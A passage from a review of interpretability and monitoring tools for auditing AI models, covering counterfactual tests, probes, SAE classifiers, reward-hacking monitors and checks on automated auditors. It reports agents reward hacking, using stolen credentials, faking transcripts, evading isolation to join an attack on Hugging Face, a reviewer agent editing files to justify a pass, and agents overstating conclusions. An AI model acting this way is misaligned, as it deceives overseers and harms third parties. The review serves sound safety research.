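All three tools tended to push Opus towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. When the NLA changed Opus's verdict, the change went in that direction more than 80% of the time. Opus seems to have treated the lack of a stated link as evidence against one. This is a mistake when a tool's output states a real link only 0.6% of the time, because the lack of a stated link should then reduce the odds of a real effect by less than 1%. Telling the agent how often the output states no link might correct the bias,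 but it wouldn't produce uplift by itself, because a shift that affects every claim equally leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Four cases in *Would this change your answer?* show how the gains and losses offset each other. In one, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. None of the NLA's explanations mentioned this limitation, so Opus correctly inferred that reminding Gemma that chatbots must write replies would change nothing. In another, Gemma had turned a headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about secret philanthropy. The explanation at the word "crew" didn't mention charity, so Opus used the same reasoning to infer that replacing "crew" with "fans" would change nothing, but this time it was wrong.

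In the other two cases, what the explanations did contain influenced Opus's predictions, once for the better and once for the worse. Gemma had misread a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the explanations repeated that phrase without mentioning the surrounding code. Opus correctly raised its estimate that Gemma would make the same error without the surrounding code, from 0.25 to 0.72. But when Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", the explanations repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, although Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Opus had noticed this when it had only the transcript, but the NLA led it to the wrong answer.

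This helps to explain why similar tools did better in auditing games, where an agent can look for concepts that are not in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. An agent learns nothing from finding "max" and "min" among the active concepts when it can read both words in the code.

### Explanations that do help

Other studies have found that explanations can improve a strong reader's predictions, which makes it less likely that the test itself was at fault. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the decisions on similar cases. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of these readers' errors, depending on which model wrote them, although 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five readers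 to the wrong answer. The cases came from tables with a few named fields, so an explanation only had to name the right fields. CHIVE's transcripts are messier, and the targets' own untrained explanations did not improve readers' predictions there.

The form of an explanation also matters to a machine reader, though fluency seems to matter little. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of their first answer. A fixed template that named the most influential sentence raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 points. Naming the most influential word changed the share by at most about one point in either direction. When another model rewrote the evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. The researchers identified the influential sentences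 by altering the passage and measuring the effect on the answer, so GPT-5-mini had causal evidence of a kind that CHIVE's tools didn't provide.

In an earlier experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Two language models that judged a larger set of explanations gained more accuracy, about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. The people saw only a sample of that set, so the comparison between people and models is loose. The results suggest that a reader's confidence is a poor measure of how useful a tool is, and that stronger readers have less to gain.

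CHIVE has a harsher example of the second point, from two target models trained to explain their own behaviour in detail. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they made strong readers worse at predicting the effects of edits, although they helped weak readers. A team that tested the explanations only with a small, cheap model as the reader would have concluded that they worked.

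### What the test leaves out

Anyone who can run the target can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool, by making the edit and seeing what happens. CHIVE accepts this limitation because running the edit is how it gets the correct answers. It also had to exclude steering and other changes to the activations, because those would approximate the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. As a result, nobody knows the highest achievable score, and some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the edit.

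Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which might give the tools more to detect. A reader of the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* suggested that many CHIVE behaviours might be habits from the training data and involve little processing. For instance, when Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show came first and in 4 of 30 when it came last.

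One of the researchers anticipated such doubts in a note added to the same post. The researcher considers CHIVE a fair test on which the tools could plausibly have helped, and the result a reason to think less of them, but argues that they are most likely to be useful for questions that input and output can't settle. One example is whether a model is refraining from serious harm because it has recognised a test. To check this by editing the prompt, someone would have to write a realistic situation in which the model could do serious harm, which is very difficult. CHIVE can't include such cases, because every claim in it has an edit that settles whether it is true.

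Defenders of interpretability also argue that the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, which an auditor then tests in other ways. The researchers examined this using four case studies from the original NLA work, including one in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked older Claude models for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the cause that the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. An auditor scanning thousands of transcripts also needs something to point out the behaviour before guessing its cause.

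### Causal claims in system cards

Developers already publish conclusions from these tools in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The researchers' summary of *Would this change your answer?* quotes one from Anthropic, that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The quote only describes a belief, but it reassures a reader only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought this illegitimate. In CHIVE, activation readings added little to an agent's ability to judge such counterfactual claims, even in cases simple enough to check.

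The timing of a reading can weaken the inference further. Auditors often take readings after the model has acted, and a representation of having deceived someone may be very different from an intention to deceive. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on tool output should count only as suggestive until someone confirms them by changing the prompt or the activations. The original NLA study largely met this standard. Šekrst and Geld observe that it supported each case study's finding with a second method.

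Most system cards also lack the comparison that produced the null result. A tool's output can look impressive even when it repeats what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. The summary suggests stating which parts of a finding were visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool. This is easy with an automated auditor, because a developer can give a second copy of the agent the same transcript without the tool. It is harder with a human auditor, who can't judge the transcript afresh after seeing the tool's output.

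### Could another tool supply the link?

The researchers leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it. The activations may lack it, because they record what a model computed for one prompt, while a claim about an edit concerns a different prompt. Two models could have identical activations on the original prompt and still respond differently to the edit, because their weights differ. So activations alone can't prove a causal claim, but they can be evidence for one. In the randomNum case, the NLA described Gemma as generating a random integer "between min and max", which helped Opus predict that renaming the parameters would correct the error.

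Rewording the output or training an NLA for longer seems unlikely to fill the gap. NLA training doesn't reward statements about what an edit would do, and Bazzani and Mossing found that extended training can lower scores on some auditing tests. It may be better to train a reader on the outcomes of experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how a target model's answer would change if someone replaced one of its activations or deleted part of its input. The trained models could make these predictions for new cases, and a copy of the target usually predicted the changes better than a different model did, even a more capable one.

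CHIVE tried something similar with its own data. After training on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted that behaviour almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the transcript. As Qwen processes a transcript, it recomputes activations much like the original ones, at every layer and token, so it had far more internal information than any of the tools supplied. But a Llama model trained on the same amount of data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. The training seems to have taught both models what Qwen tends to do, which a model can learn without access to Qwen's internals. This conflicts with the advantage that Li and colleagues found, and the researchers can't explain the difference. More data might still reveal an advantage.

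Gradients are another candidate, because they depend on the weights as well as the activations. They were the only white-box evidence that consistently helped on the Pando benchmark, but *Would this change your answer?* doesn't report testing them. For randomNum, a tool could use gradients to score each word of the prompt by its influence on the choice between the right range and the wrong one. An agent would then get a short ranking instead of 480 labels. However, gradients measure the effect of small changes, so the estimate for replacing a whole word could be poor.

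Even accurate causal measurements can mislead when causes work together. Replacing only "max" lowered Gemma's error rate by about 70 points, and replacing only "min" lowered it by about 80. Replacing both lowered it by 83, far less than the sum, because the error mostly occurs when both names are present. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching, which replaces one part of a model's computation at a time, has the same weakness. Its estimate for each part includes interactions with the others, so some parts look more important than they are and others are missed.

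An agent can handle interactions by testing combinations, as CHIVE's investigator did with the two parameter names. A complete investigation costs about $2 and can involve 450 new responses from the target. When behaviour depends on an editable part of the prompt, a tool that runs edits in batches and reports how the behaviour's frequency changes is therefore more useful to an auditing agent than a better description of activations. When no clean edit exists, as when a model may have recognised a test, the agent will need to intervene on the activations.

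## Probes and classifiers: readers that need no explanation

The tools discussed so far mostly produce text or a short ranking, because an agent or a person has to read their output. A probe takes the raw activation and returns a number. Developers already run probes on live traffic, where nobody could read a description of every token. Classifiers usually perform slightly worse on SAE features than on raw activations, but readable features can help explain their mistakes.

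### From labelled examples to an alarm

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they developed the method. They collected attack prompts and harmless ones, ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on them and saved its activations at one middle layer. They then adjusted the probe's weights to minimise a standard loss:

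loss = average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt, and p is the probability the probe assigns to the prompt being an attack. A wrong answer raises the loss far more when p is close to 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5.

The probe produces a score for every token, so it needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is to average them, which works badly on long prompts. Suppose a million-token prompt contains a 100-token request for an attack, and each token of the request scores +10 while every other token scores −1. The average is −0.9989, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. Taking the highest score instead would catch the request, but among a million harmless tokens, a few are likely to score highly by chance.

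Kramár and colleagues compromised by computing a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and taking the highest. The table shows results on very long prompts, made by surrounding a request with code. The probes were trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. All the probes but the first also passed each activation through a small neural network before scoring it.

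| How the classifier reads the prompt | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The last step is to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on separate data. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the system should almost never interrupt ordinary users.

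Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 70 billion parameters and activations of 8,192 entries, a plain linear probe adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a second model of the same size on the text takes about 140 billion. The more elaborate window probe still needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of the language-model classifiers. Its weighted error across all tests was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending only the 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores to Flash appeared to work better than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. Determined attackers can still get past both kinds of classifier.

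### Raw activations and SAE features compared

Researchers had good reason to expect SAE features to improve probes. A probe on raw activations can use any combination of thousands of numbers, including combinations that match the labels by accident. A probe limited to a few features, each standing for one concept, should be less likely to rely on such accidental matches, so it might need fewer training examples and work better on unfamiliar text.

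Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or an athlete plays basketball. They took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all applied to the raw activation.

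For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on the test data, as someone who had to choose in advance would. Reporting the best of many SAE probes on the test data would have favoured SAEs. With this procedure, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average result.

The researchers then made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and flipping up to half of the labels. SAE features gave no meaningful benefit on average under any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test text differed systematically from the training text, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. For example, one feature identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When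 the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the phrase in French.

One apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank when the researchers improved the baseline. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both they and the raw probes used the last token. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the raw probes could also draw on every token. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that this happened repeatedly, which discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to win.

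Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 research update, using a task closer to a real safeguard. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful intent, using 4,046 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks new to the probes. The raw linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes limited to a few SAE features were also nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well.

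Part of the loss occurred inside the SAE. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation scored about 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the activation itself. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced this gap only slightly. The remaining errors might mean that the SAE failed to learn a feature for harmful intent, or that the model has no single concept of it and the raw probe combines many weaker clues.

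Sam Marks, who led the hidden-objective study, objected that neither experiment tests whether SAEs find the right concepts. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. Marks would consider it a fairer test if someone read the labels and removed the features that looked irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this when they asked OpenAI's o1 to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 and 0.052, recovering only a small part of what the probes had lost.

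Newer results are mostly similar. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built monitors at the bank Barclays that estimate whether an AI agent needs to call a tool and how risky the call is. They found raw activations more predictive than SAE features but kept the features so that people could inspect the monitors. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one study in which modified SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations on safety datasets, but the raw-activation probes used only a single token.

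### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) applies probes to reward hacking, or gaming a task's scoring. It covers three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. The models hacked in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that probes work.

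Goodfire describes reward hacking broadly. In these runs, it typically meant that a model recognised a test, reasoned about hidden checks, or copied a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem itself. A model can reason about hidden checks without cheating, so a developer would need to know which of these behaviours a probe detects before using it to stop a run.

To find a signal for hacking, Goodfire used simple synthetic examples of code and took a difference in means:

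w = average h on hacking examples − average h on honest examples

The product w·h then scores any new activation. This method resembles how researchers make steering vectors and needs no step-by-step adjustment of the weights. Goodfire reports that probes for this signal generalised well beyond their training data and caught hacks that language models missed when reading the target's written reasoning.

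The transfer is important because a cue found only in the synthetic examples, such as a formatting habit, would probably not have carried over to long agent runs. Goodfire also had a commercial reason to develop this kind of transfer. According to the podcast Latent Space, the online retailer Rakuten uses Goodfire's technology to find personal data in text. Rakuten could not allow training on real customers' data, so those probes also had to learn from synthetic examples.

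Goodfire also looked for the internet text on which the signal was strongest. One passage explained that manufacturers may design computers to do well on speed tests but not on other work. Another described an image-translation system that passed its test by hiding information in the images. Both are about gaming a metric, so the signal seems related to that concept. The transfer to agent runs is better evidence, though, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in BERT the strongest examples for almost any direction share a theme.

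These passages also reveal a likely source of false alarms. The signal is strong even when a model only reads about a rigged speed test, so an honest agent that reports a broken test to its user might set off the same alarm. The logit lens had a similar weakness on the Pando benchmark, where it detected that an input mentioned a car's colour but not whether the target used that colour. A signal for the topic of cheating would not establish the claim in Goodfire's title that models "know" when they are hacking. A good check would be to run the probe on honest agents that discuss cheating.

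Context may help separate the two. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* describes monitors for agents doing simulated household tasks and online shopping, where some environments offered an easy way to cheat. The monitors combined an activation score with the agent's uncertainty about its next token and information about the decision it faced. The researchers concluded that activations alone were not enough to prevent hacking.

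Probes are also unnecessary when a program can check the output. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a Qwen model with half a billion parameters that learned to exploit a bug planted in the grading of arithmetic problems. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks such as matching strings in the answers. This is weak evidence about capable agents, because the model was small and learned only obvious tricks. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, some tried to alter their own transcripts. A monitor that reads only the transcript is less reliable when the agent may have tampered with it.

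### Cues that happen to match the labels

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be what the researcher intended. An early version of Google DeepMind's dataset took its harmful prompts from one collection and its harmless ones from another. Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated the two appeared to respond to question marks. When they checked the data, they found that every harmful prompt was an instruction, while some harmless ones were questions. A probe trained on this data could have done well by treating any question as safe, but it would then have missed a user who asked how to build a bomb.

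The accuracy score could not have revealed this problem, because validation prompts from the same two collections contain the same cue. A weight vector with thousands of entries doesn't reveal it either. The researchers could, however, read the SAE feature and check it against the data. They then removed this and other formatting differences before making the comparison described above. This also helped the raw probe, so its near-perfect score is partly due to the SAE.

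Kantamneni and colleagues found another such cue in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. One SAE feature had an AUC of 0.82 but responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space. The researchers then looked for the same cue without the SAE by running their ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text and listing the highest-scoring tokens, which were mostly punctuation.

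An SAE is therefore not essential for this kind of diagnosis, although it can save time when labelled features already exist. An SAE also separates several possible cues, whereas a single probe's highest-scoring tokens may show only the most prominent one. Whenever an auditing agent trains a probe, it could read the labels of the most distinctive SAE features, run the probe on unrelated text, and write new examples in which the suspected cue and the true label disagree. For harmful intent, these would include dangerous questions and harmless instructions.

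Features can also expose faulty labels. In a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and that the labels seemed to be wrong in those cases. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and by that vote 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than the raw probe, probably because the probe had been trained on the faulty labels and the feature had not. But many of the same errors also showed up where the raw probe's output differed from the labels, so an auditor could have found the problem without an SAE.

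### Alarms that come with a reason

A probe that returns only a score, such as 0.93, gives an agent little to question. The agent can find the highest-scoring tokens and read that part of the transcript, but it can't ask the probe what it detected there, as it could with an activation oracle.

Some monitors give up a little accuracy to provide more detail. Tatsat and Shater's monitor can list the SAE features behind a warning, and switching those features off shows whether the warning depended on them. They point out that this explains the monitor, not the agent it watches. The features could be essential to the warning without having caused the agent's decision. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap used as detectors involve a similar trade-off between accuracy and detail.

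*New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (SC Media, 2026) describes GAVEL, a system that builds the reason for a detection into the detector. GAVEL looks for activation patterns for small elements, such as "create content" and "personal information", and combines them with logical rules to detect a threat such as phishing, rather than training a single detector for a broad category such as cybercrime. Its developers want people to share and edit these rules, as security teams already do with rules for detecting malware.

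With such a system, an agent can report which elements triggered an alarm and propose a narrower rule if the alarm was false. But each element still needs its own detector, which can respond to the wrong cue, and the detectors' errors compound. If a rule requires three elements and each detector independently catches 90% of cases, the rule catches only 73%.

### Behaviours nobody thought to label

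A probe can detect new forms of a behaviour if somebody has named the behaviour. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* studied models deliberately trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. The researchers built probes from generic pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous act, yet the probes had AUROCs above 99%. The researchers found that these models represented their upcoming misbehaviour unusually clearly, so a model that acquired a similar habit by accident might be harder to catch.

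Training can also change a model after the probe is built. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor using an early version of a coding model and no model-generated examples of hacking. The monitor reduces the model's activations to a few summary variables and tracks them as the model writes. When later training made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor detected the hacking and located where it occurred.

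That is encouraging for developers, who could prepare a monitor before a problem appears, but Qu still had to decide to look for reward hacking. A probe for reward hacking would not alert anyone to a model that praises only Anthropic researchers, as one of the AuditBench targets does. An auditing agent could easily run a thousand probes to cover many more possibilities, but it would also have to deal with false alarms from each of them.

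### How many alarms are true

Even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Let π be the share of cases in which the behaviour occurs, t the share of those that the probe catches, and f its false alarm rate on the rest:

share of alarms that are true = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

The window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected caught 91.4% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts include 100 attacks, and the probe catches about 91 of them. It also flags about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only one alarm in 78 is true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 harmless prompts.

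A second reader can remove many of these false alarms with little extra computation. On the same kinds of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash also caught 91.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. If its errors were independent of the probe's, checking every alarm with Flash would leave about 84 true alarms and 21 false ones, making 80% of them true. But the probe's false alarms are probably not a random sample of harmless prompts. Many may be legitimate security questions, which Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of the time. At that rate, nearly 1,000 false alarms would remain and only 8% of the alarms would be true.

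A second reader therefore helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. Anthropic tested a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations alongside separate language models that read the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the probe stopped almost as many attacks as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, with both set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The errors of a probe and a text-reading classifier were also more independent than those of two text-reading classifiers. This is a practical reason to combine the two kinds of reader, even when they are equally accurate.

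Goodfire's benchmarks have the opposite problem. Reward hacking was so common in them that a monitor that flagged every run would have been right 50% to 96% of the time. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and raises false alarms on 10% of honest runs. If half of the runs involve hacking, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one run in 1,000 does, under 1% of them are.

A developer who wants to use such a probe where cheating is rare has to measure its false alarm rate on honest runs, and these benchmarks provide few. At a hacking rate of 96%, 1,000 runs include only 40 honest ones. If the probe raised no alarms on those 40, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

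## Checking what an automated auditor reports

An auditing agent's report contains many different claims, most of them new, whereas a probe makes the same kind of claim every time. Somebody has to check each of the agent's claims or find a good reason to trust the process that produced it.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Researchers often test an interpretability agent by having it redo work that people have already published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tries this with circuits, sets of components inside a model that together perform one task. Most of the components were attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the best-known task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and must continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found 18 heads in GPT-2 Small that do this and sorted them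 into six groups. Some heads detect which name appears twice, and others copy the remaining name to the end.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. For each of six such tasks, it received the list of components and 20 prompts, and it investigated one component at a time. It could apply the logit lens, see which tokens a head attended to, or replace a component's output with its output on another prompt. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged which published description each of the agent's descriptions matched.

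The agent agreed with the published work fairly often, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results for ten prompts and described the component in a single pass, without choosing any experiments. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or a score based on final answers couldn't detect what they added. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because the agent checked its hypotheses on new kinds of prompt, which the simpler system could not do, but their score can't show whether these checks made the agent's conclusions more reliable.

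Some of the agreement may have come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their roles. A person reading the agent's analysis would have had little reason to suspect this, because the agent never mentioned that it recognised the task, described the heads mostly in its own words, and got some of them wrong. Those errors don't rule out memory. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the published answer.

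To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, the researchers mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown to the agent = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

An agent that answered purely from memory would do equally well at any α. This one did much worse once α rose above 0.7, so it must have relied on the evidence to some extent. At lower values its score hardly changed. It may have recovered the pattern despite the noise, or filled the gaps from memory, and the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

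The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier work had described one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary passages and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Grading against the published label would have penalised the agent for noticing the discrepancy.

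Auditing games avoid both problems as long as the implanted behaviour is new. But AuditBench's 14 behaviours are public, so future agents' training data may include descriptions of them.

The researchers also propose a check that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. One set of a head's weights (KQ) determines which tokens it attends to, and another (OV) determines what information it passes on. The researchers swapped each set separately and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved:

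distance between two heads = ½ (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads were close to others in their own group and far from the rest. Across five tasks, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The agent had therefore found some real structure, though less than the human experts had. But the check covers only the grouping, so an agent could put the right heads together and still describe their job incorrectly.

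### Running the code behind the conclusion

An agent's conclusion can also contradict its own results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that review interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. The agents check coherence, meaning whether the claims match the plan and the results. To test reproducibility, one agent repeats the experiments without access to the original report, and another compares the results. To test generalisability, an agent tries the finding on a new model or new data.

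The researchers applied this to 30 projects. An AI agent had replicated a known study in ten of them and explored an open question in another ten, and people had written the rest. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. That figure makes them look worse than they were, because it includes mundane problems such as missing software packages and counts a failure in any one of three runs.

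The agents' mistaken conclusions are more worrying. One agent that replicated the Mary-and-John study wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. In its own test, its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, when a correct circuit should retain most of it. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents make such errors because they remember the published study. Another agent, which studied how a model handles unanswerable questions, reported that its proposed circuit was important, even though disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.

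Both agents had run the right experiment and had the evidence against their conclusion. This is worse than the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench, where agents mostly overlooked or misread a clue. A third agent calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples without mentioning this, and human reviewers missed it. The agent reported 0.66, while a rerun on the full dataset gave 0.72, so the shortcut didn't make the result look better.

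Projects run by people had similar gaps. The public code for one study lacked the scripts for its probing experiments and its tests against attacks. The researchers may well have run those experiments, but nobody else could repeat them from the released code.

Three experts reviewed the same projects with the same checklists and found 87 failures, spending an average of 2.2 hours on each project. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these failures and reported 51 others. It usually took less than half an hour to review an agent's project. Its judgements agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time. When it could only read the report, or read the code without running it, agreement fell to about 45%, partly because it marked too many checklist items as failed.

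The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both MechEvalAgent and the experts missed. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the failures that the experts found. If it also caught 77% of all failures, the 118 it reported imply a total of about 153, of which both missed about 15. The real number could be higher, since a failure that is hard for one reviewer to spot is often hard for another. It could also be lower, because some of the 51 failures that only MechEvalAgent reported may not be genuine. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they helped write the study and rated only one of MechEvalAgent's three runs.

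The experts also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one case, an agent reported +0.13 as a neuron's average effect, but the number came from a single translation task. An AI reviewer can save a person hours of work, but somebody still has to check it. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, despite being told not to, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to files and track every change.

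### AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation

A person can review one of those projects in an afternoon, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals with far more material. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two people from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to finish.

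The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This case shows which errors an AI reader makes even when the evidence is already in words, as these transcripts were. It provides no evidence about formats for activations.

Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

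The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it temporary network diagnostics. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first may have made it sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the action. It adds to the concern that the readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that its readers were lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

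Missed evidence was harder to detect. An early search for deception overlooked that agents had faked the output of commands in their own transcripts. A later search specifically for tampering found 96 transcripts with faked output but missed others, including one from the agent that had started the main message board. METR had earlier tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their senders and found three in the transcripts it had at the time. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. When an AI reader reports that it found nothing, its search may have missed evidence that is in the transcripts.

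The readers produced over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could verify, so the investigators concentrated on questions with definite answers. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so the readers estimated it from times mentioned nearby. To test the estimates, the investigators hid known times one by one and compared each with the method's estimate. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. This test was easier than the real task, because known times tend to occur close together. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

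They tested whether the final set of transcripts was complete with another sample of 100 random messages from the board. Their agents traced 93 of the messages to the exact action that had posted them, and another six to a likely sender.

The investigators had no comparable way to test whether a summary gave a fair account of events. They read many passages themselves, but the AI readers had usually selected them, and a passage often made little sense without its context. Reading a selected passage can show that a claim about it is false, but not that the AI reader left out something more important. METR believes that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

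### Hypotheses with tests attached

If nobody can read everything an agent read, the agent can at least state its claims in a form that people can test. Barez makes this a central requirement in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, an Oxford research agenda. Barez wants an agent to propose an explicit hypothesis about the model's internals, test it, and explain the result in terms that an expert in the relevant field can assess, rather than rely on a trained reader such as an activation oracle.

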